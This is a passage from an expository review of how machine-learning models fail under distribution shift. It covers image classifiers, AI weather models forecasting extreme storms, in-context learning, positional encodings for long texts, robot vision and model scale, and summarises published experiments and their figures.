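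The agents' choices were still consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score every object, then used the scores to predict the rest. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. Shape usually mattered more than colour. They also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history, but so far it has been tried only on simple mazes.

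Agents trained on one object and then another often kept a preference for features of the first, even when the second did not share them. Training had long since stopped rewarding that preference, and a test with only the second object would not have revealed it.

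## Tests on naturally different data, from photographs to extreme weather

Experimenters created most of the shifts described so far, by adding noise, lengthening a puzzle or moving a camera. They can't set the severity of a natural shift, such as a new hospital, a later year or an unusual storm, which changes many things at once by amounts that are hard to quantify. Tests on natural shifts resemble ordinary use more than tests on distorted images do, but they usually give only two results per network, one on familiar data and one on new data.

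### A straight line across many networks

Two results per network can reveal a pattern if enough networks are tested. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and new images. Some of the new images were collected by closely following the method used for the original test set. Others came from satellites in later years or from wildlife cameras in new places.

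They plotted each model as a dot, with its accuracy on familiar images along the horizontal axis and its accuracy on new images along the vertical one. For many shifts, the dots lay close to a straight line after a probit transform of both accuracies:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar images) + b.

As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell-curve function. It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98 to 99% counts about eleven times as much as a rise from 50 to 51%.

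One of the new test sets, CIFAR-10.1, contains newly collected photographs with the same ten labels as CIFAR-10. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope a of 0.842 and an offset b of −0.216 for this set. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would score about 88% on CIFAR-10.1, and a network with 80% would score about 69%.

The fit was very close, with an R² (which is 1 when every dot lies on the line) of 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Longer training and more training images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. Much older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as modern networks. The fit was looser for the wildlife cameras, where networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest.

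The bell-curve model of thresholds may explain the straight line. In it, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) equals (μ − s)/σ, where μ is a network's mean threshold, σ is the spread of its thresholds and s is the severity. If networks differ only in μ, higher severity lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) equally for all of them, so the line has a slope of 1. If the thresholds are also more spread out on the new images, the slope is less than 1, as it is for CIFAR-10.1. This explanation is a conjecture, because Miller and colleagues did not measure thresholds.

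Each dot on the plot is one network tested on one shift, and the horizontal axis shows the network's accuracy on familiar images, not the size of the shift. The line therefore doesn't show how accuracy falls as the shift grows, though it can look as if it does. A network that drops from 95% to 88% may be declining gradually or may be about to collapse under a slightly larger shift. The plot can't show which, because it includes no test sets with smaller or larger shifts.

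### When better networks do worse on new data

The pattern broke down on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Networks had to decide whether each image contained a tumour, and were tested on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each network design.

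The relationship was also weaker for Gaussian noise, which fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that networks that do best under mild noise often do badly under strong noise.

Accuracy on new data can even fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues reported this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), where "ID" means familiar data and "OOD" means new data. They started with ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The trade-off was much clearer when they used a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. They also found inverse relationships, to some extent, in four of five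 other datasets.

Their explanation is that some features that help on familiar data mislead on new data. Suppose 95% of toucans in the training photographs are in forests and 95% of pelicans are at sea, but in the new photographs only 5% of toucans are in forests and 5% of pelicans are at sea. A classifier that looks only at the background scores 95% on familiar photographs and 5% on new ones. One that looks only at the bird's shape might score 90% on both. Anyone choosing by accuracy on familiar photographs would pick the background classifier, which does far worse on the new ones.

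Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they kept only the networks with ten passes of retraining and plotted all ten seeds together, the downward slopes disappeared. The dots formed a vertical band because networks with nearly equal accuracy on familiar hospitals varied widely in accuracy at the new one. Comparing many designs, as most studies do, doesn't necessarily help, because different designs often rely on the same features.

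Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, networks that did better on familiar images also did better on new ones. They then corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained networks until they reproduced every training label. Among these networks, those that did better on familiar images did worse on new ones. When training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels, the relationship stayed positive, though weaker than with correct labels.

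To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details that are irrelevant to the right answer. These details do little harm while they vary as they did in training, but a shift can move many of them in the same direction. Sanyal and colleagues analysed this effect for linear classifiers. Suppose, for example, that a classifier answers "toucan" when its score is positive, and a photograph of a toucan scores 10. The classifier also gives a weight of 1 to each of k irrelevant details. If a shift lowers each detail independently by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the score falls by 0.2k on average, with a standard deviation of √k.

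| Irrelevant details used | Average score after the shift | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 16% |
| 100 | −10 | 84% |
| 400 | −70 | about 100% |

The same shift makes pelicans safer, because their scores are already negative.

More training data may not solve this problem. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with wrong labels, adding data raised accuracy on familiar inputs and lowered it on new ones.

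### Estimating accuracy without labels

An owner who moves a network to a new hospital usually has plenty of new images but no correct labels for them. The straight line would give an estimate of accuracy, but measuring its slope and offset directly requires correct labels. Baek and colleagues instead estimated them from *agreement*, the share of images to which two networks give the same label, which can be measured without correct labels.

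In tests of hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts, agreement between pairs of networks followed a straight line wherever accuracy did, with nearly the same slope and offset. A developer can therefore train several networks, measure how often each pair agrees on familiar and new images, and fit a line to the transformed results. Putting a network's accuracy on familiar images into the line's formula gives an estimate of its accuracy on the new ones.

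The table applies the published slopes and offsets for two fresh collections of CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Familiar accuracy | CIFAR-10.1, accuracy line | CIFAR-10.1, agreement line | CIFAR-10.2, accuracy line | CIFAR-10.2, agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 70% | 64% | 68% |
| 90% | 81% | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| 95% | 88% | 89% | 84% | 88% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two lines differ by at most one percentage point. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line is about four points too high. Six collections had a close linear fit, and CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of them where the two slopes differed by more than chance could explain. Where the straight-line pattern held, Baek and colleagues' full method had an average error of 2 percentage points or less.

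An owner can also tell, without labels, when the method is likely to fail. On Camelyon17, accuracy did not follow a line and neither did agreement (R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement), so the scattered agreement results would be a reason to distrust the estimate. The evidence for this check is empirical. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious reason why agreement and accuracy should be linked this way, and the matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, not for older methods. In principle, two networks that rely on the same misleading background would agree while both were wrong.

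### Storms stronger than any in training

A weather forecast consists of quantities such as temperature and wind speed, so a tester can measure the size and direction of its errors, whereas a classifier's label is only right or wrong. Researchers can also sort past weather by strength and withhold the extremes from training. This gives weather tests a meaningful scale of severity, which most natural shifts lack.

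An AI weather model takes a snapshot of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the next one, often six hours later. It repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Conventional models instead calculate the weather from the equations of physics.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, withheld strong storms from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet. "Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but absent from the training record. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they excluded every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). These samples made up a quarter of the training data and included roughly all storms of Category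 3 and above. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept every strong storm. They trained five copies of the model on each version of the data and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms with pressures below 970 hPa.

The copies trained on strong storms predicted the storms' strength fairly well, though somewhat too low. The control did about as well as the copies trained on all the data, so the smaller dataset did not cause the errors made by the copies trained without strong storms. Those copies forecast falling pressure for about a day, but the fall slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely reached 980 hPa. When they started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they wrongly predicted that it would weaken.

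Nothing in the model's output indicated that these forecasts were wrong. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, so a city that evacuates only for a forecast of Category 4 or higher would not have evacuated. Average scores did not reveal the problem either, because the model predicted global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms about as well as before. The forecasts leveled off just past the range of the training data, rather than drifting back to average weather as Kang and colleagues' classifiers drifted toward a constant guess.

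Checking the forecasts against physics would not have caught the error. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure balance each other in a known way. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, but so did those of the model trained on all the data.

Sun and colleagues then left strong storms out of the training data for only one ocean at a time, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The model now predicted that strong storms in that ocean would intensify, and for many of them the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. It was less accurate than with the full data, although it did about as well for three of the 13 western Pacific storms. Strong storms outside the tropics, which had stayed in the training data throughout, did not help in the same way. Their pressures were just as low, but different physical processes drive them, so the type of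 storm in the training data mattered more than its pressure.

### Rain that was new only to Dubai

An event that is unprecedented in one place need not be off-distribution for a weather model, because similar events may be familiar worldwide. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, while the highest local value in the training data was 33 millimetres. Yet Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

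The training data included similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought at least as much rain. To test whether GraphCast had learned from them, the researchers capped the rainfall in those storms at 30 millimetres and trained the model further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, while its forecast of the wind and pressure patterns remained good. The researchers call this learning from other regions "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local storms.

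The experiment is good evidence that rainfall elsewhere influenced the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data trained the model to predict no more than 30 millimetres from storms of this kind, rather than simply leaving out heavy rain. The 2025 experiment, which removed strong storms and trained a model from scratch, is a cleaner test of extrapolation.

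Forecasts can also be too low for events within the range of the training data. For the five wettest comparable storms in a later test period, each with more than 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres five days ahead, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. Part of the reason is that many AI models smooth out small, intense features. If a model forecasts a downpour slightly out of place, the usual error score penalises it twice, once for the rain it missed and again for the rain it put in the wrong place, so forecasting weaker rain over a larger area tends to score better. A third model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 millimetres one day ahead, which suggests that smoothing, rather than the event's rarity, caused much of its error.

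There is also some evidence that neural networks can go beyond the strongest event in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates realistic storms instead of forecasting particular ones. After training without the most extreme storms, it still produced many in the excluded range. Generating storms is easier than forecasting them in one respect, since a generated storm need not match a real one at a given time and place.

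### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Withholding storms from the training data means retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation, so other researchers have tested existing models on weather that broke records after the training period. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined a record separately for each calendar month and each square of a global grid. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events in neighbouring squares.

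Most of the AI models predicted temperature better than HRES over all weather in 2020, but HRES predicted record-breaking temperatures better at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models made hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts. If a model's forecasts for a town levelled off at the town's old record of 38°C, the error would be 1°C on a 39°C day and 5°C on a 43°C day. The error in degrees would grow gradually, but an alarm triggered by forecasts of 40°C or more would miss every day that hot.

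Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison is unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single number and are trained in a way that favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 40°C, and the record is 39°C. The best forecast by average squared error is 38°C, yet it will be 2°C too low on every record-breaking day. A model that always predicted 40°C would have no error on those days but would be 4°C too high on the others.

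The objection weakens the evidence for a cap, because weather that breaks a record by a wide margin is usually more surprising, and even an ideal forecast of the average would have errors that grow with the margin. But it does not fully explain why HRES did better. In the example, a model that picked 36°C or 40°C at random would also be 2°C too low on average on record-breaking days, and its typical error would be larger. So HRES must have had some other advantage on those days, such as better information about the coming heat or a general tendency to forecast higher temperatures. Its lead was also greatest for short forecasts, when the possible outcomes differ least and averaging should matter least.

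Selecting days by their outcome can favour models that forecast too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues ran another test on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better, though this test included far fewer events.

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by testing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). The table gives the improvement in this score for record heat three days ahead and the share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for forecasts up to five days ahead.

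| Ensemble | Improvement over the physics ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 39–45% |
| Physics with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles were clearly better than the uncorrected physics ensemble. A simple statistical correction, of a kind weather services routinely apply, removed most of the physics ensemble's complete misses but did not fully close the gap in the Brier score. The AI ensembles' warnings were also well calibrated. Heat records occurred about 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as the AI ensembles forecast, compared with 1.48 times for the uncorrected physics ensemble.

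The result depends partly on which dataset of past weather the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Judged against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their lead and sometimes did worse than the physics ensemble. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, they again did better than the physics ensemble, by 7 to 19% on the Brier score. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble.

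Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of forecast. AI models that give a single number understate records, while AI ensembles can give better probabilities of record heat than a leading physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and say their results do not rule out an extrapolation problem. Most of these records also test extrapolation less strictly than the withheld cyclones did. A temperature that breaks London's July record is common in hotter places, so a model may have learned about such heat elsewhere, as GraphCast seems to have learned about heavy rain.

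### Realistic cyclones with weak winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test because the strongest are rare everywhere. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2 on storms from 2025. WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's location better than the European physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast did for 78%. But both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and medium forecast lengths, while the physics ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

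The forecast storms still looked realistic. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure. The rank correlation between the two, which is −1 when stronger wind always comes with lower pressure, was −0.88 in the reference data and −0.83 and −0.84 in the AI forecasts. A forecast that is too weak therefore resembles a real but weaker storm. FourCastNet, when trained without strong cyclones, also produced plausible output that underestimated the extremes. A monitor that checks for impossible or erratic output would probably miss this error.

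The two cases may have different causes. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, and both newer models were first trained on it. Even after further training on more detailed data, their storms remained close to ERA5's in strength, so some of the shortfall may come from accurately reproducing the weak storms in the training data. That can't explain FourCastNet's failure, because Sun and colleagues trained and tested it on ERA5.

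Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, provide evidence that better data can correct forecasts that underestimate wind speeds. They attribute the error to the coarse grid, whose points are about 28 kilometres apart, too far to capture a cyclone's strongest winds. They also trained their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones with recorded wind speeds. Three days ahead, its wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate on average than those of HAFS, a specialised American physics model. They equate this gain with a decade of progress in conventional forecasting.

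Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. The evidence supports this for cyclones like those in the historical record. But they retrained WeatherNext Cyclones for each test year on all earlier data, including strong storms, so its success does not show what it would forecast for a cyclone stronger than any on record. Physics-based models also remained useful. At long forecast lengths, the plain average of existing models that American forecasters use for wind speed was more accurate than WeatherNext Cyclones alone. When Alet and colleagues combined the two with tuned weights, the forecasts were about 6% better on average than the existing models' average.

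## Experiments that change the training data or the model

Sun and colleagues could identify a cause in the cyclone experiments because they changed only the storms in the training data. Most comparisons between networks can't isolate a cause, because the networks differ in data, design and size at once. Researchers have also run controlled experiments on image classifiers, language models and robots.

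Changing the training data or the model can improve a degradation curve by moving the break point, so that the same drop happens at a higher severity, or by flattening the curve, so that performance falls over a wider range of severities. In the bell-curve model of thresholds, raising the mean μ moves the break point and raising the spread σ flattens the curve. Moving the break point lets the network tolerate a larger shift, but its owner gets no more warning before performance drops.

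### Why CLIP copes with new kinds of pictures

OpenAI's CLIP models learned from 400 million captioned images. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's smaller loss: the number of training images, the choice of images, the use of captions in training, the wording of the labels at test time, and the training objective, which rewards a network for matching each image to its own caption.

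They compared networks by their *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy predicted by the ImageNet line.

The line is the same kind that Miller and colleagues fitted, and here it is fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Higher overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't raise a network's score.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained the same kind of image network on these pictures twice, once with the captions and once with ordinary labels. Both versions fell close to the same line, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

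They then removed nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify about 1.7 million of them, using labels from a simple search for category names in the captions. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9% with the same training images. Its effective robustness was also similar.

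Miller and colleagues found that more images of the same kind only move a network along the line, which suggests that the number of images doesn't explain CLIP's robustness. Changing the wording of the labels or the training objective also made little difference. That leaves the choice of images, and Fang and colleagues credit their diversity. The evidence for diversity is weaker, because the researchers did not vary it alone, and Flickr collections differ from ImageNet in other ways. Each test set also gives only one result per network, so the experiments can't show whether better data changed the point at which accuracy drops abruptly or made a gradual decline less steep. CLIP's training data also doesn't protect it from every change in its inputs, since mild noise on handwritten digits lowered its accuracy sharply.

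### How many tasks a model needs to see

Experiments on *in-context learning* control diversity directly. In this kind of learning, a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave small transformers (the design behind most language models) problems of the form

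y = w·x + noise,

where x is a list of eight numbers and w is a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of x and y, and the model predicts y for the next x. Each w is a separate task. The researchers varied the number of tasks in training from a handful to about a million, but kept the model and the total number of training sequences the same.

A model can solve these problems in two ways. It can work out which training task best fits the examples, which is ideal for those tasks but fails on new ones, or it can estimate w from the examples alone, which works for any task. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved as if they were using the first method. As the number of tasks grew, they shifted towards the second.

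The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra training on the same tasks made the model more specialised below the threshold and more general above it. The change was smooth at any fixed amount of training, but became sharper with more training.

Raventós and colleagues also tested the model on tasks that blend two training tasks in different proportions. A model trained on 32 tasks did much worse than the general method on an even blend. Training on 32,768 tasks made performance vary less with the proportions, and the model did about as well as the general method on every blend.

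Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how different the training tasks were from one another. Each task was defined by w, a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one, then tested them on directions all the way round to the opposite side. When the training angle was less than about 120°, error was low inside the trained region and rose outside it, so training on a wider region mostly moved the break point. Above that angle, error was low in every direction and there was no break point. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135°.

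A 120° region contains about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions but only 75% in three. The threshold was still near 120° in three dimensions, so the share of tasks in training can't determine it. A few widely scattered tasks were not enough, so the number of tasks mattered too.

These are toy problems, and a wider training range does not always remove the failure. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes otherwise identical transformers trained on numbers between −*a* and *a*. Raising *a* from 1 to 5 or 10 kept errors low over a much wider range of test inputs, but performance still declined further out. When *a* was 100, the model made large errors even inside its training range, perhaps because the much larger target values made training harder.

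The general solution may also be temporary. In the mathematical model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general solution appears first if there is enough diversity, but a specialised one eventually replaces it. More diversity makes the general solution last longer. Raventós and colleagues saw no such replacement above their threshold when they trained small models for four times as long, though they studied a different kind of task.

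### How a language model keeps track of position

The design of a model can also determine where it fails. Attention gives each earlier token a score, which softmax turns into a weight. A transformer needs a record of each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern of numbers to each token according to its position. Rotary encoding, now the most common method, rotates pairs of numbers inside the model by angles proportional to the token's position, so the score for two tokens depends on the distance between them.

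Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, trained models on passages of 1,024 tokens, changing only the encoding and keeping everything else the same, including the random seed. The table gives the models' *perplexity* on longer passages. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely ones.

| Passage length | Sinusoidal | Rotary | T5 bias | ALiBi |
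|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| 1,224 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| 1,524 | 29.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| 2,024 | 51.1 | 31.2 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| 4,024 | 144.0 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| 16,024 | 453.3 | 107.0 | Out of memory | 18.0 |

T5 bias changes each score by a learned amount that depends on distance. ALiBi, the researchers' own method, lowers each score in proportion to distance.

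The sinusoidal model fails more abruptly than these averages show. The first 1,024 tokens of a 2,024-token passage are within the trained length, so the model should predict them as well as before. For the average to reach 51.1, perplexity on the remaining 1,000 tokens must be about 138.

ALiBi's flat curve is less impressive than it looks, because its penalty makes distant tokens almost irrelevant. Even in the attention head with the mildest penalty, a token 2,560 places back has 10 subtracted from its attention score, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 22,000. When Press and colleagues gave every prediction as much earlier text as possible, ALiBi's perplexity stopped improving with passage length. They concluded that its earlier gains probably came from having a smaller share of predictions near the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text. Perplexity can therefore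 stay flat even if a model makes no use of the extra text.

### Unfamiliar angles and diluted attention

Rotary encoding rotates some pairs of numbers quickly and others slowly. A pair that turns 0.05° per token covers only 205° in a training passage of 4,096 tokens. If the model compares tokens 5,000 places apart, that pair is at 250°, an angle it never reached in training. Fast pairs complete many full turns during training, so longer distances produce no new angles for them.

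Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, tested this explanation by changing only the encoding in models with a billion weights. They trained each model on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Near the end of that range, the models with an encoding had perplexities of 17.2 to 17.5, while a model without one had a perplexity of 21.0. Between positions 8,000 and 16,000, the perplexity of a rotary model with slower rotations than usual exceeded 450, while that of HoPE, which keeps the fast rotations and removes the slow ones, stayed near 19. This is strong evidence that the slow rotations cause the sharp rise in perplexity. *LeRoPE* (2026), which describes a rotary encoding with learned speeds, adds that rescaling only the most influential group of rotations prevents this rise.

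Researchers can also adjust the encoding after training. YaRN slows some of the rotations so that a long text stays within the range of angles used in training, and it sharpens the attention weights. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied YaRN to a rotary model trained with a context length of about 8,000 tokens, without changing the model's weights. The table shows how often the model found a single fact hidden in a longer text.

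| Text length in tokens | Rotary | Same weights with YaRN |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 0% | 99% |
| 32,000 | 0% | 92% |
| 64,000 | 0% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 0% | 44% |

YaRN moved the failure to longer texts and made it more gradual. It helped much less when the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, where accuracy fell from 42% at 8,000 tokens to 6% at 32,000. Because YaRN changes both the angles that encode position and the sharpness of attention, this test can't separate their effects.

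Changing the position encoding can also slow a model's decline without delaying its start. *Beyond Real* (2025) reports that, in models with 376 million and 776 million weights, perplexity started to rise at the same input length with its modified rotary encoding as with the standard one, but rose more slowly.

Models also fail on long texts for reasons other than unfamiliar angles. Hu and colleagues' standard model, using HoPE instead of rotary encoding, still found 99% of single facts at 16,000 tokens, but only 75% at 32,000 and none at 128,000. They attribute much of this decline to dilution, in which every extra token takes some attention weight from the relevant one. If the relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token, it receives 73% of the weight among 8,000 others, 41% among 32,000 and 15% among 128,000.

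Accuracy can fall abruptly even though the weight falls gradually in this example. When the text contained several similar facts, the same model's accuracy fell from 92% at 16,000 tokens to 4% at 32,000. This fits Raju and Netrapalli's account, in which small errors in attention do no harm until they add up enough to produce a wrong token.

Limiting how much text the model attends to can prevent dilution. The HiLS design, which selects a fixed number of relevant chunks, found 99% of single facts at 512,000 tokens, 64 times the training length, when used with HoPE. NSA, another design with a fixed limit, kept its attention almost as stable but found only 25% at 32,000 tokens because it increasingly selected the wrong chunks.

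### Longer training can bring the failure closer

Training for longer usually improves performance on familiar inputs, but it can make a model fail sooner on unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues compared a HiLS model without position encoding at 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Its average accuracy on three tasks rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at the trained length but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000 tokens. A token's position also became easier to read from the model's internal signals, which suggests that the model had come to rely on positions specific to its training length.

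The same can happen in recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a running summary. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) describes a small model that began to fail beyond its 1,024-token training length only after training on more than 7.5 times the usual amount of text for its size. A developer who tested either model only at its training length would not see the problem develop.

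More varied training can help here as well. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, gave tokens random position values during training. This made the values needed for longer texts familiar, and the models did better on those texts. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, instead removed the position encoding after training. Once briefly recalibrated, the models could handle longer texts without training on any.

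### Recalibrating a robot's vision

YaRN restored retrieval without changing any weights, which showed that the model had not lost its ability to find a fact. A similar experiment tested whether robots that fail after a camera moves have lost the skill or only misread the scene.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on simulated LIBERO tasks. Its success rate was about 96% with new lighting or textures but only 48.5% from new camera angles. They kept the whole model fixed and adjusted only the 2,048 features that its visual part passes on:

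new feature = (1 + γ) × old feature + β.

Each feature has its own γ and β, for a total of 4,096 adjustable numbers. The researchers set them using one demonstration of each task from the new angle, and success rose to 87.1%. Success was 90.8% when they adjusted the visual part with 4.7 million numbers, and 90.3% when they adjusted the whole model with 467 million.

This is good evidence that the robot could still perform the tasks and that its main problem was perception. The parts that turn visual features into movements never changed, and such a small adjustment is unlikely to have taught the robot new movements. The number of adjustable values does not explain the result either. Adding 131,000 of them as extra inputs, instead of correcting the visual features, gave an average of 75.1% across changes in camera, lighting, texture and noise, below the unadjusted model's 83.6%.

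After the more thorough adjustment, the success rate declined only slightly as the change in camera angle grew, from 94.6% for small changes to 90.0% for medium ones and 87.9% for large ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues give only an average for the unadjusted model, so their results can't show how the adjustment changed the shape of the decline. The method also requires someone to notice that the camera has moved and record new demonstrations, so it repairs a failure after it happens and does not make the original model fail more gradually.

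### Whether larger models fail later

Larger models tend to be more accurate on both familiar and shifted inputs. To find out whether size itself changes the curve, researchers have to compare models with the same training data and design. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes two closely matched image classifiers, with the same training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares they divide a picture into). The table shows their failure rates on ImageNet-C.

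| Severity level | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 52.1% | 46.1% |

The larger model's failure rate rises by 38 points, compared with 43 for the smaller model, and reaches the smaller model's level-four rate about a third of a level later. The larger model therefore fails slightly later and slightly more gradually, but the two curves have much the same shape. The choice of training data mattered about as much as model size. Two CLIP models of the same larger design, each trained on a different collection of about 400 million images, had average failure rates of 24.8% and 28.9%, a gap of 4.1 points, compared with an average gap of 3.4 points between the two model sizes in the table.

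*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) tested a wider range of models, all first trained on the same 300 million images, and also found that size helps: errors fell steadily as the models grew, on both altered and unaltered images. Vision-language models can behave differently. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that when LLaVA-OneVision grew from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 28.5% to 37.9%, but laying text over the picture changed 12.6% of its answers, up from 8.6%. Some of those answers changed from wrong to right, so the larger model was less stable but not necessarily less accurate on images with added text.

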